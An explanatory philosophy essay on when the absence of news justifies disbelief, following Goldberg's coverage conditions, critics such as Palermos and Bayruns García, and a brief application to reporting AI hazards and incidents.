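# "If that were true, I would have heard about it by now": when silence in one's sources is evidence

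## What does "I would have heard about it by now" claim?

People often reject a claim because nobody they rely on has reported it. Epistemologists, the philosophers who study knowledge and justified belief, gave this habit little systematic attention until Sanford Goldberg of Northwestern University took it up around 2010. In a later column for the Illinois Times, Goldberg described telling a progressive friend that extreme poverty in the world had fallen significantly over two decades. The friend confidently denied it, saying that if it were true, he would have heard about it by now.

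The friend was wrong. Poverty had fallen, but with relatively little news coverage, so he could easily have missed it. The same reasoning works elsewhere. A person who has not heard that the Eiffel Tower has collapsed can conclude that it is still standing. A sports fan who fears that the team will trade its star player can take the absence of news as a sign that it has not done so yet. Goldberg calls this reasoning the "no news shortcut" and asks when it is safe. He does not ask anyone to give it up. Nobody has time to check each morning that the tower, the government and the banks are still there.

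### The form of the inference

Let *h* be the claim in doubt, the one that would have made news if it were true. The reasoning then has two premises and a conclusion:

1. If *h* were true, I would have heard about it by now.
2. I have not heard about it.
3. So *h* is false.

For the tower, *h* is "the Eiffel Tower has collapsed". For Goldberg's friend, *h* is "extreme poverty has fallen significantly". Philosophers put the "not" in different places when they state this inference, so here *h* is always the claim one has not heard, and the conclusion is always that *h* is false. In a passage from Goldberg's 2010 book, quoted in Gerken's *Critical Study of Goldberg's Relying on Others* (2012), *p* is the doubted claim and the thinker ends up believing not-*p*. Eric Bayruns García's *How Racial Injustice Undermines News Sources and News-Based Inferences* uses *p* for the belief the thinker ends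 up with, so the premise becomes "if not-*p* were true, I would have heard about it by now".

Goldberg calls the premise "if that were true, I would have heard about it by now" the truth-to-testimony conditional. The phrase is also the title of an essay, Goldberg (2011). A person's *sources* are the people and institutions she relies on to discover and report truths on a subject. Her *coverage* of the subject is the degree to which those sources would discover such truths and get them to her in time. A *coverage-supported belief* is a belief that *h* is false, held because she would have heard by now if *h* were true.

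The friend's argument is valid, so if its conclusion is false, at least one of its two premises must be false. The premise that he had not heard was presumably true. Such a premise can be false, because people forget things they once read, and Goldberg remarks that few pieces of information are as memorable as the collapse of the Eiffel Tower would be. But people are mostly good judges of whether they have heard a striking piece of news.

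That leaves the conditional, on which the argument almost entirely depends. It is a claim about one's sources. To find out whether the friend was entitled to it, one would look at what his newspapers print about slow changes in distant countries, not at poverty statistics. Goldberg's column lists what a person assumes in using the shortcut: the facts are easy to observe, capable reporters would find and publish them, and the person would come across the reports in an ordinary day. The collapse of the tower easily meets these conditions, because it would happen at a particular hour in front of crowds and could be reported in one sentence. A fall in world poverty is harder to observe. It happens on no particular day, and nobody can see it by standing in the street.

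How well people know a subject is therefore a poor guide to whether they may use the shortcut. Bayruns García describes two cases. Victoria, who works in Manhattan, overhears a co-worker say that Canada has declared war on the United States. She dismisses it because she would have read about it in the *New York Times* or the *Washington Post*. Jim, a white industrial worker in Detroit in the mid-1980s, overhears a co-worker say that the police keep stopping Black drivers in Jim's neighbourhood for no legitimate reason. He dismisses this too, because he would have read about it in the *Detroit Free Press*. Victoria is right and Jim is wrong, even though Jim lives in the city he has a false belief about and Victoria may know next to nothing about Canadian politics. The difference is that Victoria's newspapers would have carried the story if it were true, and Jim's would not.

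The same sources can support the conditional for one claim but not for a similar one. The more specific *h* is, the less likely it is that someone would have heard about it if it were true. Levy (2026), in *Social Epistemic Warrant?*, imagines a YouTube video claiming that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, should have put the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide at 2.45 to 3.98 degrees Celsius instead of 2.5 to 4. Levy holds that a layperson could not dismiss this claim by saying that she would have heard about it. The correction is too small for the media to report, and for all she knows scientists have already accepted it. But she would certainly have heard if climate scientists had given up the view that carbon dioxide warms the planet at all.

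The conditional can also stop being true without anyone noticing. Goldberg observes that many people still assume more local coverage than exists now that the number of local news outlets has fallen sharply. Someone who was once right to say "if the council had done that, I would have read about it" may go on saying it for years after the last reporter stopped attending council meetings, because a resident at home can't tell whether nothing happened or nobody reported it.

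### Three neighbouring ways of reasoning

Goldberg's terms distinguish between inferring from silence and trusting what one is told, which are easy to confuse. Hundleby (2021), in *Epistemic Coverage and Argument Closure*, points out that the "truth-to-testimony" step runs logically opposite to the "testimony-to-truth" step. A person who believes a report infers the fact from the report, whereas one who relies on silence reasons that there would have been a report if the claim were true, and concludes from the lack of one that it is false.

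The two kinds of reliance require different qualities in a source. *The epistemology of absence-based inference* (Pedersen and Kallestrup 2013) mentions in a note that *Der Spiegel* published an obituary of the elder George Bush online in December 2012, while he was still alive. Readers who believed it were misled by a false report. Goldberg's friend went wrong even though his newspapers may never have printed anything false about poverty. A careful monthly magazine that checks every line but covers few subjects is an excellent source to believe, but its silence is very poor evidence that something didn't happen. An office gossip who repeats every rumour, true or false, deserves little credit when reporting a dismissal, but would have mentioned one if it had happened. Checking the accuracy of every report one reads would not prevent mistakes like the friend's, which is why Goldberg treats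 the problem as separate from that of "fake news".

The bare argument from ignorance is that nobody has proved *h*, so *h* is false. Logic textbooks rightly call this a fallacy, since nobody may have tried to prove *h*, or the proof may be very hard to find. Pedersen and Kallestrup note that the textbooks also allow exceptions, and they credit Goldberg with the first systematic account, within epistemology, of what makes the exceptions good. The bare argument lacks the conditional. "Nobody has reported a collapse" supports the conclusion that there was none only when one adds that somebody would have reported it. Their paper also discusses the slogan that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence, which Donald Rumsfeld, then US defence secretary, used in answer to critics of the war in Iraq. They are inclined to think that he was not entitled to use it there. The slogan is too strong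 as a general rule. They argue that, with good enough coverage, a lack of evidence that would justify believing *h* can itself justify believing that *h* is false.

Hundleby instead uses the theory of argument, treating Goldberg's inference as a special case of an idea of Douglas Walton's. Walton asked when the parties to a dispute may properly treat a question as closed. Goldberg's inference is an extreme case because the listener closes the question with hardly any exchange, dismissing a surprising claim by appeal to what everyone would have heard. That seems a fair description of what the friend did to Goldberg. It also shows a practical drawback, since a person who says "I would have heard" usually stops asking for the evidence.

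An inference from one's own search has the same logical form: if the passport were in the drawer, I would have seen it. Pedersen and Kallestrup deliberately word their account to cover eyesight as well as newspapers. The difference is in how much the person knows about the search. Someone who has emptied a drawer and found no passport can say exactly where she looked. Archaeologists reason this way too. Wallach (2019), in *Inference from Absence*, finds that they frequently argue from what they have failed to find, and often give such arguments the same standing as arguments from objects they have found. An excavator knows which trenches the team dug and how finely it sieved the soil. Goldberg's friend was relying on a search by other people, and he had no idea whether anyone had carried it out.

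### Justified belief and knowledge

Goldberg works within reliabilism, which explains knowledge and justification by looking at how a person came to hold a belief. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008), reliabilists hold that any adequate account of either must mention the reliability of the process that produced the belief, or some other feature that bears on getting at the truth. Seeing a nearby object in good light is a reliable process, while wishful thinking is an unreliable one. In the simple version that Olsson gives in a bibliography entry on reliabilism, a belief is justified if and only if a reliable process produced it, and a person knows something if and only if her belief is true and a reliable process produced it. She need not be aware that the process is reliable.

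Levy stresses that coverage is a reliabilist principle. People have it when their sources are in fact reliable and news does circulate, and they can wrongly believe they have it. Goldberg's friend was probably as sure of himself as anyone is about the Eiffel Tower. From the inside, there may be no relevant difference between using silence to dismiss a bad objection to good science and using it to dismiss a good objection to bad science.

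A belief can also be justified without being knowledge. It may be false, because a process that usually leads to the truth sometimes does not. Even a justified, true belief may fall short of knowledge if the person was merely lucky. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces this point to Edmund Gettier, who in 1963 described people who had solid grounds for a true belief but could easily have been wrong.

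Bayruns García adapts Victoria's case to show how a belief based on silence can be true by luck. Suppose that her newspapers could not report declarations of war during the hour in which she wondered about Canada. There is no war, so her belief is true. Her expectation that she would have heard is normally correct, so on Goldberg's view the belief is justified. But the conditional was false for that hour, because she would have heard nothing even if Canada had declared war, so she does not know that there is no war. Had Canada declared war, her belief could have been just as justified but false. Goldberg sets out five conditions under which silence gives knowledge, and for a justified belief he also asks that the believer be sensitive to how well her sources cover the subject. The gap between justified belief and knowledge matters to someone deciding what to do about a danger, because the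 danger may exist even if she was entirely reasonable in thinking that she would have heard about it.

### Hazards, incidents and the case of AI

Many of the claims people dismiss this way are warnings, and with a warning it is often unclear what *h* is. Suppose someone warns that AI systems could help an amateur disable a city's water supply, and a listener answers that she would have heard about it by now. She may mean that she would have heard of such an attack, or that she would have heard that the systems can give such help. The first is a claim about an *incident*, a particular event in which harm occurred or nearly occurred. The second is a claim about a *hazard*, a way in which a system could cause harm, whether or not it has done so.

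Official usage differs slightly from this. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, a paper for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, use "AI incident" only for events and circumstances in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to actual harm. The harm may be to people's health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. They use "AI hazard" for events and circumstances that could plausibly lead to such harm, including near misses. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts near misses as incidents, and adds that no consensus definition had emerged as of July 2025. The wider sense of "incident" is more useful for reasoning from silence, because a near miss is an event with a date and perhaps a witness, so someone can report it.

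Perset and Aranda use a chemical plant to illustrate risk, and the example also works here. If the plant exploded, everyone in the town would know, most of them from hearing the blast. If a valve had corroded to the point where an explosion was likely, perhaps two engineers would know. A resident who has heard nothing can be sure that the plant has not exploded, but she can conclude very little about the valve. She also can't infer that the valve is sound from the lack of an explosion, since a valve can stay that corroded for a long time before it gives way.

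AI resembles the valve more than the explosion. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers of general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do many kinds of task, keep most of what they know about their products to themselves, and commercial pressures often discourage them from sharing their risk assessments or the details of how they develop their systems. Much of the evidence about what a system could do is therefore held by a few companies, and a newspaper reader who waits to hear of a hazard is waiting for one of those companies, or someone with access to it, to disclose one. The report also describes gaps in scientific understanding, so in some cases nobody may have the evidence yet. Disclosure rules could help with what a company knows and withholds, but they cannot reveal a hazard that its own staff have not found.

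Someone who says "by now" also assumes that enough time has passed for the news to arrive. An hour is plenty for news about the Eiffel Tower, but nobody can say with much confidence how long would be enough for news of a hazard in a model that a company released last month. The report describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, in which the technology changes rapidly while evidence about new risks often emerges slowly.

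Silence about AI can still be evidence in some cases. If the maker of a widely used chatbot had shut it down for good last week, users would have noticed within minutes and reporters within the hour, so a person who has heard nothing can safely assume that it is still running. But she can't assume, from the same silence in the newspapers, that the company found nothing dangerous when it tested its next model.

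## What must be true of one's sources for silence to give knowledge?

In the sixth chapter of *Relying on Others* (2010), Goldberg lists five conditions and holds that a coverage-supported belief that meets all of them is reliable enough for knowledge. Palermos (2015) reproduces the list in Goldberg's wording in *Spreading the Credit*. *How Racial Injustice Undermines News Sources and News-Based Inferences* applies it to Victoria, the Manhattan worker who overhears that Canada has declared war on the United States and rejects the claim. Victoria comfortably meets all five conditions. The easiest way to see what each one does is to change one detail of her case and keep the rest the same.

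### The five conditions

The *source-existence condition* requires that some group in the hearer's community be disposed to report on the relevant sort of matter. Victoria has several such groups, including the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post*. Suppose the co-worker had said instead that a hardware shop in Moose Jaw, Saskatchewan, had stopped selling to Americans. Victoria still reads her papers carefully and has seen nothing about it, but she would have seen nothing even if it were true, because nobody she relies on follows hardware shops in Saskatchewan. A Moose Jaw newspaper might well print the story, but that would help Victoria only if she or someone she hears from reads that newspaper.

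The condition that a source exists can't fail alone, since a source that doesn't exist can't cover anything reliably either. Pedersen and Kallestrup fold Goldberg's first three conditions into a single one about the source. It is still worth asking first whether the source exists, because one can check this quickly by trying to name who would have reported the thing.

A source can also exist but miss most of what happens. The *reliable-coverage condition* therefore requires the source to be good at both uncovering truths in the domain and publicising them. The *Times* does both for declarations of war. But suppose the rumour is that the Canadian cabinet privately discussed cutting off electricity exports to New York last spring. The *Times* would want to find this out and would print it, but most of what ministers say in private never reaches a reporter. So although Victoria has the right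 sort of source, plenty of time and a working phone, she can't conclude from its silence that the cabinet didn't discuss the idea.

Specialists may discover something that the media don't report. Levy imagines a video with apparent evidence that the Bronze Age eruption of the Santorini volcano happened around 2500 BCE, rather than between 1627 and 1600 BCE, as researchers had thought. If the evidence were good, specialists might well have found it and changed their minds. A layperson couldn't tell whether they had, because she has no reason to expect the media to report a change of opinion on such an esoteric point.

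How reliable a source is also depends on how one defines the domain. The *Times* must be close to perfect on wars with neighbouring countries and a good deal worse on Canadian politics in general, and the rumour Victoria heard falls in both domains. As Gerken notes, Goldberg sets aside the general form of this difficulty, the "generality problem" of which type of process a belief should count as coming from when it fits many types with different track records.

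The third condition, Goldberg's *sufficient-interval condition*, requires "some sort of coordination" between when the hearer expects news and how quickly the source can make the discovery. Bayruns García supposes that Victoria expects to see a report of a declaration of war on the *Times* website within about an hour, and that the *Times* can publish one that quickly. If Canada had declared war four minutes ago, she would have heard nothing, even though her papers were as good as ever and her phone was working, because someone would still be writing the story.

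A slow source can meet this condition if the reader waits long enough. Someone who gets all her news from a weekly magazine can rule out a war that began last month. Palermos gives everyday examples with very different intervals. Twenty minutes of listening to the radio is enough to conclude that there is no protest in the city centre. Having seen the office gossip yesterday helps one conclude that no colleague has lost a job in the past few days.

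The interval also limits how recent an event silence can rule out. In the Canada case, Victoria thinks the rumour over only a few minutes after hearing it. If a report can take an hour to appear, then at ten o'clock she can conclude only that Canada had not declared war by nine. To reject the rumour outright, she also has to assume that the event her co-worker was talking about would be at least an hour old. She may have good reason to assume that, but it has to come from something other than the silence.

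The *silence condition* is that Victoria has in fact encountered no relevant report, which is easily confused with her remembering none. Suppose the *Times* sent out an alert at five in the morning, and she read it half asleep and forgot it. Her sources were not at fault, and "if it were true, I would have heard about it by now" is true, because the story was true and she did hear it. Her mistake is in the other premise, that she has not heard. Goldberg describes the inference as starting from the subject's belief that she has no memory of having been told, and that belief can be true even if she was told and forgot.

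This condition has to be about reports from the sources Victoria is relying on. She has already heard a report that Canada declared war, from her co-worker. If every report counted, nobody could use silence to reject a rumour, because one has to hear a rumour to reject it. Levy makes this explicit when restating the condition, saying that the claim comes from someone outside the set of informants whose silence the hearer appeals to.

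Finally, the *receptivity condition* requires that she would come across a report if her sources made one. In Victoria's case this means, among other things, that her internet connection works. If it failed overnight and her browser is still displaying yesterday's front page, the *Times* could announce a war and she would see the same page. She meets the silence condition, since no report has reached her, but there is no reason to think that one would have reached her if the *Times* had published it.

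A person can be receptive without reading anything herself. In another of Palermos's examples, a parent knows that Madonna was still alive this morning because the parent's teenage daughter, who avidly follows the singer on Twitter, seemed fine at breakfast. If Madonna had died, the daughter would have been upset. Pedersen and Kallestrup discuss a related requirement, that news has to spread beyond the source that first picks it up. They credit it to Axel Gelfert, who calls it "epistemic penetration". A global news agency depends on its reporters in the field, and national agencies depend on the global one. A story can fail to be passed on at any of these steps, so a person can miss it even if she reads every word of her newspaper.

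### Why the five together are enough

The five conditions form an argument when put in the order in which news travels. Suppose the doubted claim, *h*, is true. Then somebody is disposed to report it and would have discovered and published it, they would have done so by now, and the hearer would have come across the report. This is the truth-to-testimony conditional, which combines four of the conditions. The fifth, the silence condition, adds the premise that the hearer has not heard of *h*. It follows that *h* is false.

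The five conditions do not guarantee that the belief is true, because a reliable source can occasionally miss a story. But Goldberg, like other reliabilists, does not require certainty. He claims that the conditions are sufficient for what he calls "K-reliability", which Pedersen and Kallestrup explain as the reliability that yields knowledge when the belief is also true.

A person who meets none of the five conditions might still know in some other way that there is no war, for instance because she works for the Canadian defence minister. But Bayruns García writes that a coverage-supported belief counts as knowledge only if it meets the conditions, and Pedersen and Kallestrup hold that their merged condition on the source is necessary for a good inference from absence. They seem to be right about knowledge gained from silence, since one of Victoria's two premises was false in every version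 of her morning in which a condition failed.

Pedersen and Kallestrup also offer a more formal way to think about the source. Let E(*p*) mean that the hearer has evidence for *p* through her reliance on the source. They propose that with good coverage, for a high proportion of claims in the domain,

E(*p*) if and only if *p*.

This combines two requirements. The first is that if E(*p*) then *p*, which means the source does not mislead her. The second is that if *p* then E(*p*), which means the source does not leave things out. The inference from silence requires only the second.

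The whole principle also supports their reply to the slogan about absence of evidence. Suppose the hearer has no evidence for *h*. By the second requirement, *h* is false, so not-*h* is true. By the same requirement applied to not-*h*, she has evidence for not-*h*. So wherever the principle holds for both a claim and its negation, a hearer who lacks evidence for the claim has evidence against it. It is a little hard to say what this evidence consists of, since no newspaper prints a daily notice that Canada remains at peace, and Pedersen and Kallestrup devote a separate section of their paper to making sense of it. The words "a high proportion" also allow some exceptions, and the hearer usually cannot list them.

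A true belief that meets the five conditions can still be true by luck, so Goldberg, as Bayruns García reports him, also requires that the belief not be a Gettier case. Here Goldberg distinguishes global from local reliability. A way of forming beliefs is globally reliable if it yields mostly true beliefs in the sort of circumstances in which people normally use it. It is locally reliable if it does so in circumstances like the person's current ones. On Palermos's reading of Goldberg, a true belief is knowledge if the process that produced it is reliable in both ways.

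The standard illustration is Alvin Goldman's story of a driver who looks at a real barn in a district full of barn façades. His eyesight is reliable in general, but it would often mislead him in this district, and he is looking at the one real barn only by luck. Gerken uses the story to explain how a belief can be justified and true without being knowledge. For a parallel case about silence, suppose a prankster has put dozens of copies of the *Times* website online, identical except that they leave out all foreign news, and Victoria happens to click on the real one. Her source exists and covers wars reliably, and she would have seen a report of a war on the page she opened. But she could very easily have opened one of the copies. If knowledge excludes luck of this kind, she doesn't know that there is no war, though she has done nothing wrong.

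### Calibrated expectations

Most of the five conditions concern newspapers, clocks and phones, and Victoria could meet them without thinking about them. Goldberg treats whether she is *justified* as a separate matter, which depends on her. Her conclusion rests on her beliefs that she remembers no report and that she would have heard by now. According to Goldberg, the conclusion is justified only if the second belief is, and that depends on whether she is sensitive to the conditions under which she gets reliable coverage. He describes a process by which people's expectations become "calibrated" to the institutions and practices that gather and spread news in their community.

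Suppose Victoria has a colleague, Walter, who is convinced that he would have heard about anything, and so dismisses the war, the hardware shop and the cabinet's discussion alike. He reads the same papers as Victoria, and he is right about the war. But he would think "I would have heard" about any rumour, and for most rumours that would be false. Victoria, unlike Walter, bases her expectations on the coverage she actually gets, so she says "I would have heard" about the war but withholds judgement about Moose Jaw.

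The two accounts of Goldberg's view disagree about whether Walter knows that Canada has not declared war. According to Bayruns García, a belief need only meet the reliability conditions to be knowledge, and the believer's own sensitivity matters only for justification. Walter would then know something he is not justified in believing. According to Palermos, Goldberg requires both global and local reliability for knowledge but only global reliability for justification. On that reading, whoever knows is also justified, and Walter neither knows nor is justified, because his way of arriving at the premise is unreliable. Palermos's reading seems to fit reliabilism better, since a reliabilist could hardly ignore how Walter came to hold this belief.

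Goldberg's wording suggests that calibration need not be deliberate. He writes of a subject's "sensitivity" to the relevant institutions and her "sense of what they portend" for her coverage. Someone who has followed the news for twenty years has seen what kinds of events lead the front page and how soon after they happen, and she has never seen a story there about a hardware shop in Saskatchewan.

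Calibration can also go out of date. If reporters stop covering the council and a resident still expects to read about it, she is in Walter's position with respect to the council. A reader's experience may also give her the wrong expectations from the start, as Jim's did in Detroit, if her newspapers neglect a subject and she has no other way to learn how much they leave out.

### Why silence is not a kind of testimony

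Goldberg's central thesis about testimony does not extend to coverage, even though relying on silence, like relying on what other people tell us, makes a person dependent on others for what she believes. Most of his book is about that dependence.

The thesis starts from two cases. In one, a hearer believes a competent, sincere speaker. In the other, her twin believes a speaker who is trying to mislead her but says something true by accident. Nearly everyone agrees that the first hearer knows and the second does not. Goldberg adds that the second is not even justified, although she may have done exactly what the first did. His reason is the *extendedness hypothesis*, which holds that the process that forms a belief based on testimony includes what went on in the speaker's mind as well as in the hearer's. Goldberg is proposing which processes to count when judging how reliable a belief is,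 whereas traditional reliabilists count only those in the believer's own head. As Malmgren points out in a review of *Relying on Others* for *Mind*, he is not claiming that minds literally spread into other people.

Goldberg defends this by comparing testimony with memory. If someone forms a belief carelessly, it is still a careless belief when she recalls it perfectly. He mentions the programmers' slogan "garbage in, garbage out". When the reliability of a process's output depends on the reliability of its input, he argues, an assessment has to include whatever produced the input. This applies only where there is an input that came from a cognitive process whose reliability can be assessed. A speaker's statement qualifies, since it comes from the speaker's perception, memory and reasoning. Gerken and Malmgren both doubt that testimony resembles memory closely enough for this argument to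 work.

Silence does not meet even the first requirement. When the *Times* reports a war, Victoria's belief has an outside input, and one can ask how the reporter came by it, but if the *Times* reports nothing, there is no statement to trace back to anyone. The inputs to her inference are then her own two beliefs, that she remembers no report and that she would have heard. One can ask how she came by those, but on Goldberg's view the answer concerns her calibration, not the minds of journalists.

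The hearer's community still matters as a background condition. Goldberg imagines two people who are exactly alike internally, but one lives where the press covers a subject thoroughly and the other where coverage is weaker. They reason in the same way from the same expectations, yet their conclusions differ in reliability and so can differ in justification. Goldberg takes this to show that the justification is partly social. Palermos replies that the individual alone does the calibrating.

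Oddly, this contrast means that an undetectable failure by a speaker takes away the hearer's justification, while an undetectable and temporary failure by a silent source takes away only her knowledge. Gerken discusses a case from Frederick Schmitt in which a doctor appears to test a patient carefully for strep throat, but is really just guessing, and announces that the patient certainly has it. According to the extendedness hypothesis, the patient's belief is unjustified, however convincing the doctor was. Victoria likewise cannot detect the hour in which her newspapers could not have reported a war, but Bayruns García takes Goldberg to hold that her belief during that hour is justified, because her expectation is usually correct.

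Levy reads Goldberg differently. He writes that some reliabilists would let people keep their justification when a failure of this kind is merely local, but that Goldberg would not. This is hard to reconcile with the view Palermos reports, on which justification requires only global reliability. Levy may have had testimony in mind. The laypeople in his paper depend on what climate scientists tell them as well as on hearing if the scientists change their minds, and the extendedness hypothesis would be stricter about what the scientists tell them.

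## Can silence justify a belief if one cannot check one's sources?

Imagine two women, Nora and Ruth, who live in different towns and whose minds are exactly alike. Each reads a weekly local paper. Each hears from a neighbour that the council has sold the public swimming pool to a developer, and dismisses it because she thinks she would have read about it by now. Both are right that the pool hasn't been sold. But Nora's paper sends a reporter to every council meeting, while Ruth's prints whatever the council's press office sends in, and the press office doesn't send in bad news. Neither woman knows how her paper gets its council stories.

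Ruth doesn't know that her pool is unsold, because she would have believed the same thing if the council had sold it. It is harder to say whether her belief is justified, because she reasoned exactly as Nora did, from the same memories and expectations.

One reason to treat them alike comes from Alvin Goldman, the founder of reliabilism about justification, who suggested that justification depends on how a person deals with the input from her environment. Malmgren's review of *Relying on Others* finds this somewhat intuitive as a claim about the person whose belief is in question. Nora and Ruth had the same input, a paper with nothing in it about the pool, and dealt with it the same way. Similarly, Frederick Schmitt held that the patient whose doctor seems to test thoroughly for strep throat, but is really guessing, is as justified as one whose doctor did the test properly.

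Goldberg disagrees with Schmitt's verdict and, as Gerken reports, finds no support for it except that the patient can't tell the two situations apart. But the patient also couldn't tell the difference if he were hallucinating both the doctor and the test, and Schmitt is less willing to call him justified in that case. Goldberg adds that the verdict breaks the link between justification and truth, a link that a reliabilist can hardly give up.

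Gerken thinks traditional reliabilists have better grounds for Schmitt's verdict than Goldberg allows. He discusses the case assuming that doctors where the patient lives are generally reliable. If they are, believing one's doctor is a good policy, even though it failed this patient. The same is not true of Ruth's reliance on her paper, which misses bad news about the council every week.

### Palermos's objection

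Nora and Ruth are like Goldberg's two people who are alike internally but live with different coverage. In his passage on that pair, which Palermos quotes in full, Goldberg writes that any difference in the global reliability of their beliefs "supervenes on more than what is going on in their respective heads". So two people can differ in global reliability without any difference inside their heads. Goldberg takes justification to be a matter of global reliability, so Nora can be justified while Ruth is not.

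Palermos finds this claim curious because Goldberg has just argued that justification depends on whether a person has calibrated her expectations to the coverage she gets, and has called the institutions that provide the coverage background conditions. If both women are well calibrated, Nora expects to read about the sale of a pool and Ruth does not, so their minds are no longer alike. Ruth also no longer concludes anything from her paper's silence about the pool. Her community has affected which beliefs she can form, but according to Palermos, whether the beliefs she forms are justified depends solely on how well she has calibrated her expectations. He concludes that Goldberg has shown that people need a community to have coverage-supported beliefs, but not that the justification of those beliefs is social.

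The argument does show that two well-calibrated people in different communities must have different expectations. But Nora and Ruth are not both well calibrated, because they have the same expectation, which is correct in one town and wrong in the other. Palermos accepts this possibility in a footnote, where he says that if two such people rely on the same conditionals, at least one of them is unreliable. Goldberg's passage seems to require only this possibility.

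In the same footnote, Palermos objects to Goldberg's talk of more and less reliable coverage. Palermos argues that a truth-to-testimony conditional is either true or false, so a belief based on it is either reliable or not. A single conditional is either true or false, but reliability concerns how a way of forming beliefs performs over many cases. If Nora and Ruth each say "I would have read about it" about a hundred rumours, and Nora is right 97 times and Ruth 60, Nora is more reliable.

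Part of the objection survives. Ruth's case shows that justification can depend on one's surroundings, but that dependence doesn't make justification social. Eyesight is more reliable in clear air than in fog, and nobody calls vision social for that reason. Goldberg would have to explain why a bad newspaper differs from fog. He can't appeal to the extendedness hypothesis, because he denies that it applies to silence.

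The comparison between the women also depends on which circumstances count as normal when judging global reliability. If Ruth's normal circumstances are her own town, her expectations about the council fail the test. If they include every town where people read a local paper and reason as she does, both women use the same process in the same range of places and are equally justified. Goldberg's passage assumes the narrower range. That is sensible for someone who has always lived in Ruth's town, but less clearly so for someone who moved there from Nora's town last week.

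### Sharing the credit

Palermos prefers to explain the role of the community with the *credit account of knowledge*, on which a person who knows something deserves credit for having got it right. He uses a version from Duncan Pritchard, in which the true belief must come from a reliable process that is properly integrated with the person's other cognitive abilities, so that her success is "to a significant degree" creditable to her.

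A believer can deserve a significant degree of credit for a belief even if she deserves less than half of it. Suppose Jenny gets off a train in an unfamiliar city and asks the first person she meets for directions. Jennifer Lackey used a case like this to argue that most of the credit for the resulting belief belongs to the stranger, which is a problem if knowledge requires most of it to belong to the believer. Palermos replies that Jenny deserves enough credit, because she wouldn't have believed someone who was obviously drunk. But the believer has to contribute something. If Peter Higgs telephoned anonymously to announce that the Higgs boson exists, a listener who knew nothing of physics would not come to know it from the call, however much credit Higgs deserved.

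Nora deserves credit for expecting the right amount from her paper, remembering that she has read nothing about a sale, and drawing the conclusion. The paper deserves the rest. Palermos anticipates the objection that light would then deserve credit whenever someone sees something. He answers that people give credit only to what contributes intentionally, and that a source one relies on for news does intend to report it. Requiring intention would also distinguish newspapers from fog.

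The answer doesn't fit all of his own examples. The parent who infers from a daughter's calm at breakfast that Madonna is alive relies on the daughter's expression, which she doesn't intend as a report of anything. One could say the parent relies instead on the people she follows on Twitter, but the inference would fail without the daughter.

A more serious limitation is that this is an account of knowledge, whereas Goldberg was trying to show that *justification* is social. It explains quite well how Nora's knowledge that the pool is unsold depends on her paper. But Ruth doesn't know in any case, and dividing the credit for knowledge doesn't settle whether she is justified.

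### Brief failures and lasting ones

If Nora's reporter had flu and missed one meeting, her paper's silence about that meeting would give her no evidence about it, but she would have no way of knowing this. She would be in the same position as Victoria during the hour when Victoria's newspapers could not report a war. Bayruns García and Levy read Goldberg differently on this kind of case.

A passage from Goldberg that Palermos quotes settles the matter in favour of Bayruns García, who counts such a belief as justified. Goldberg writes that a person's sensitivity to her community's institutions determines the *global* reliability of her coverage-supported beliefs. One missed meeting hardly affects that reliability. Levy says otherwise, but only in a parenthesis and without a citation. So by Goldberg's standard, Nora's belief is still justified during the week of the flu, although it isn't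 knowledge.

Ruth's position is more like that of Thomas, an eighteenth-century Philadelphian in another of Bayruns García's cases. Thomas hears that settlers viciously attacked a Native American village outside Germantown two months ago. He dismisses the report because he thinks he would have read about the attack in the *Pennsylvania Gazette*. There was no such attack, so he is right. But newspapers of the time rarely reported violence by settlers, which was common, so Bayruns García concludes that Thomas's true belief is unjustified. Two months was plenty of time for the news to arrive, and waiting another year would not have made his belief any better justified.

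This verdict can seem harsh, since Thomas may have been as careful as anyone he knew. Palermos raises a related worry about Goldberg's treatment of testimony, on which a hearer's belief can be unjustified even though the hearer has done nothing blameworthy. For silence, it seems best to separate blame from justification. Ruth and Thomas have done nothing wrong, but they formed their beliefs in a way that would have misled them just as easily if the rumours had been true.

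### When a lack of evidence is evidence

So far the question has been whether Nora may conclude that the pool is unsold. Pedersen and Kallestrup argue for the stronger view that, when coverage is good, her lack of evidence for a claim gives her evidence against it. This follows from their principle that, for a high proportion of claims, she has evidence for a claim through her source if and only if the claim is true. They model this principle on the one that *p* is true if and only if *p*.

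If we leave out "a high proportion" for the moment and write *h* for "the council has sold the pool", the argument has two steps. If Nora has no evidence for *h*, then *h* is false. If *h* is false, then not-*h* is true, so she has evidence for not-*h*. The ordinary inference from silence stops after the first step and needs coverage only of *h*. The second step needs coverage of not-*h* as well. As Pedersen and Kallestrup note, the result is equivalent to saying that she always has evidence for *h* or for not-*h*.

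Few sources are that complete. Pedersen and Kallestrup suggest that we cannot realistically hope for anything like their principle in arithmetic, because of the incompleteness theorems. Kurt Gödel showed that if a consistent set of axioms can be listed by a computer and is strong enough for elementary arithmetic, some arithmetical statements can be neither proved nor disproved from it. Someone whose only evidence was proof from those axioms would have no evidence for such a statement or its negation, though one of the two is true.

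Local papers have a more ordinary gap, since they would print "Council sells pool" but not "Council has still not sold pool". If evidence means a printed report, then Nora's paper covers *h* but not not-*h*. She can take the first step and conclude that the pool is unsold, but the second step fails. If the paper's silence instead counts as her evidence for not-*h*, the argument works, but only by assuming that silence can be evidence, which is what it was supposed to show.

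On some questions a newspaper would report either answer. Suppose the council votes on its budget on Tuesday, and Friday's paper reports neither approval nor rejection, though either would be news. By the reasoning above, if the paper doesn't report approval, the council rejected the budget, and if it doesn't report rejection, the council approved it. Both can't be true, so the paper didn't cover the vote.

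Putting "a high proportion" back weakens the result, because the argument uses the principle twice. A hundred yes-or-no questions have two hundred possible answers, each of which is a claim. Suppose the principle holds for 95 percent of these claims, which leaves ten exceptions. If the exceptions are the true answers to ten different questions, the reader has no evidence either way on those questions. A principle that fails for 5 percent of the claims can therefore leave her without evidence on 10 percent of the questions, and she can't tell which ones.

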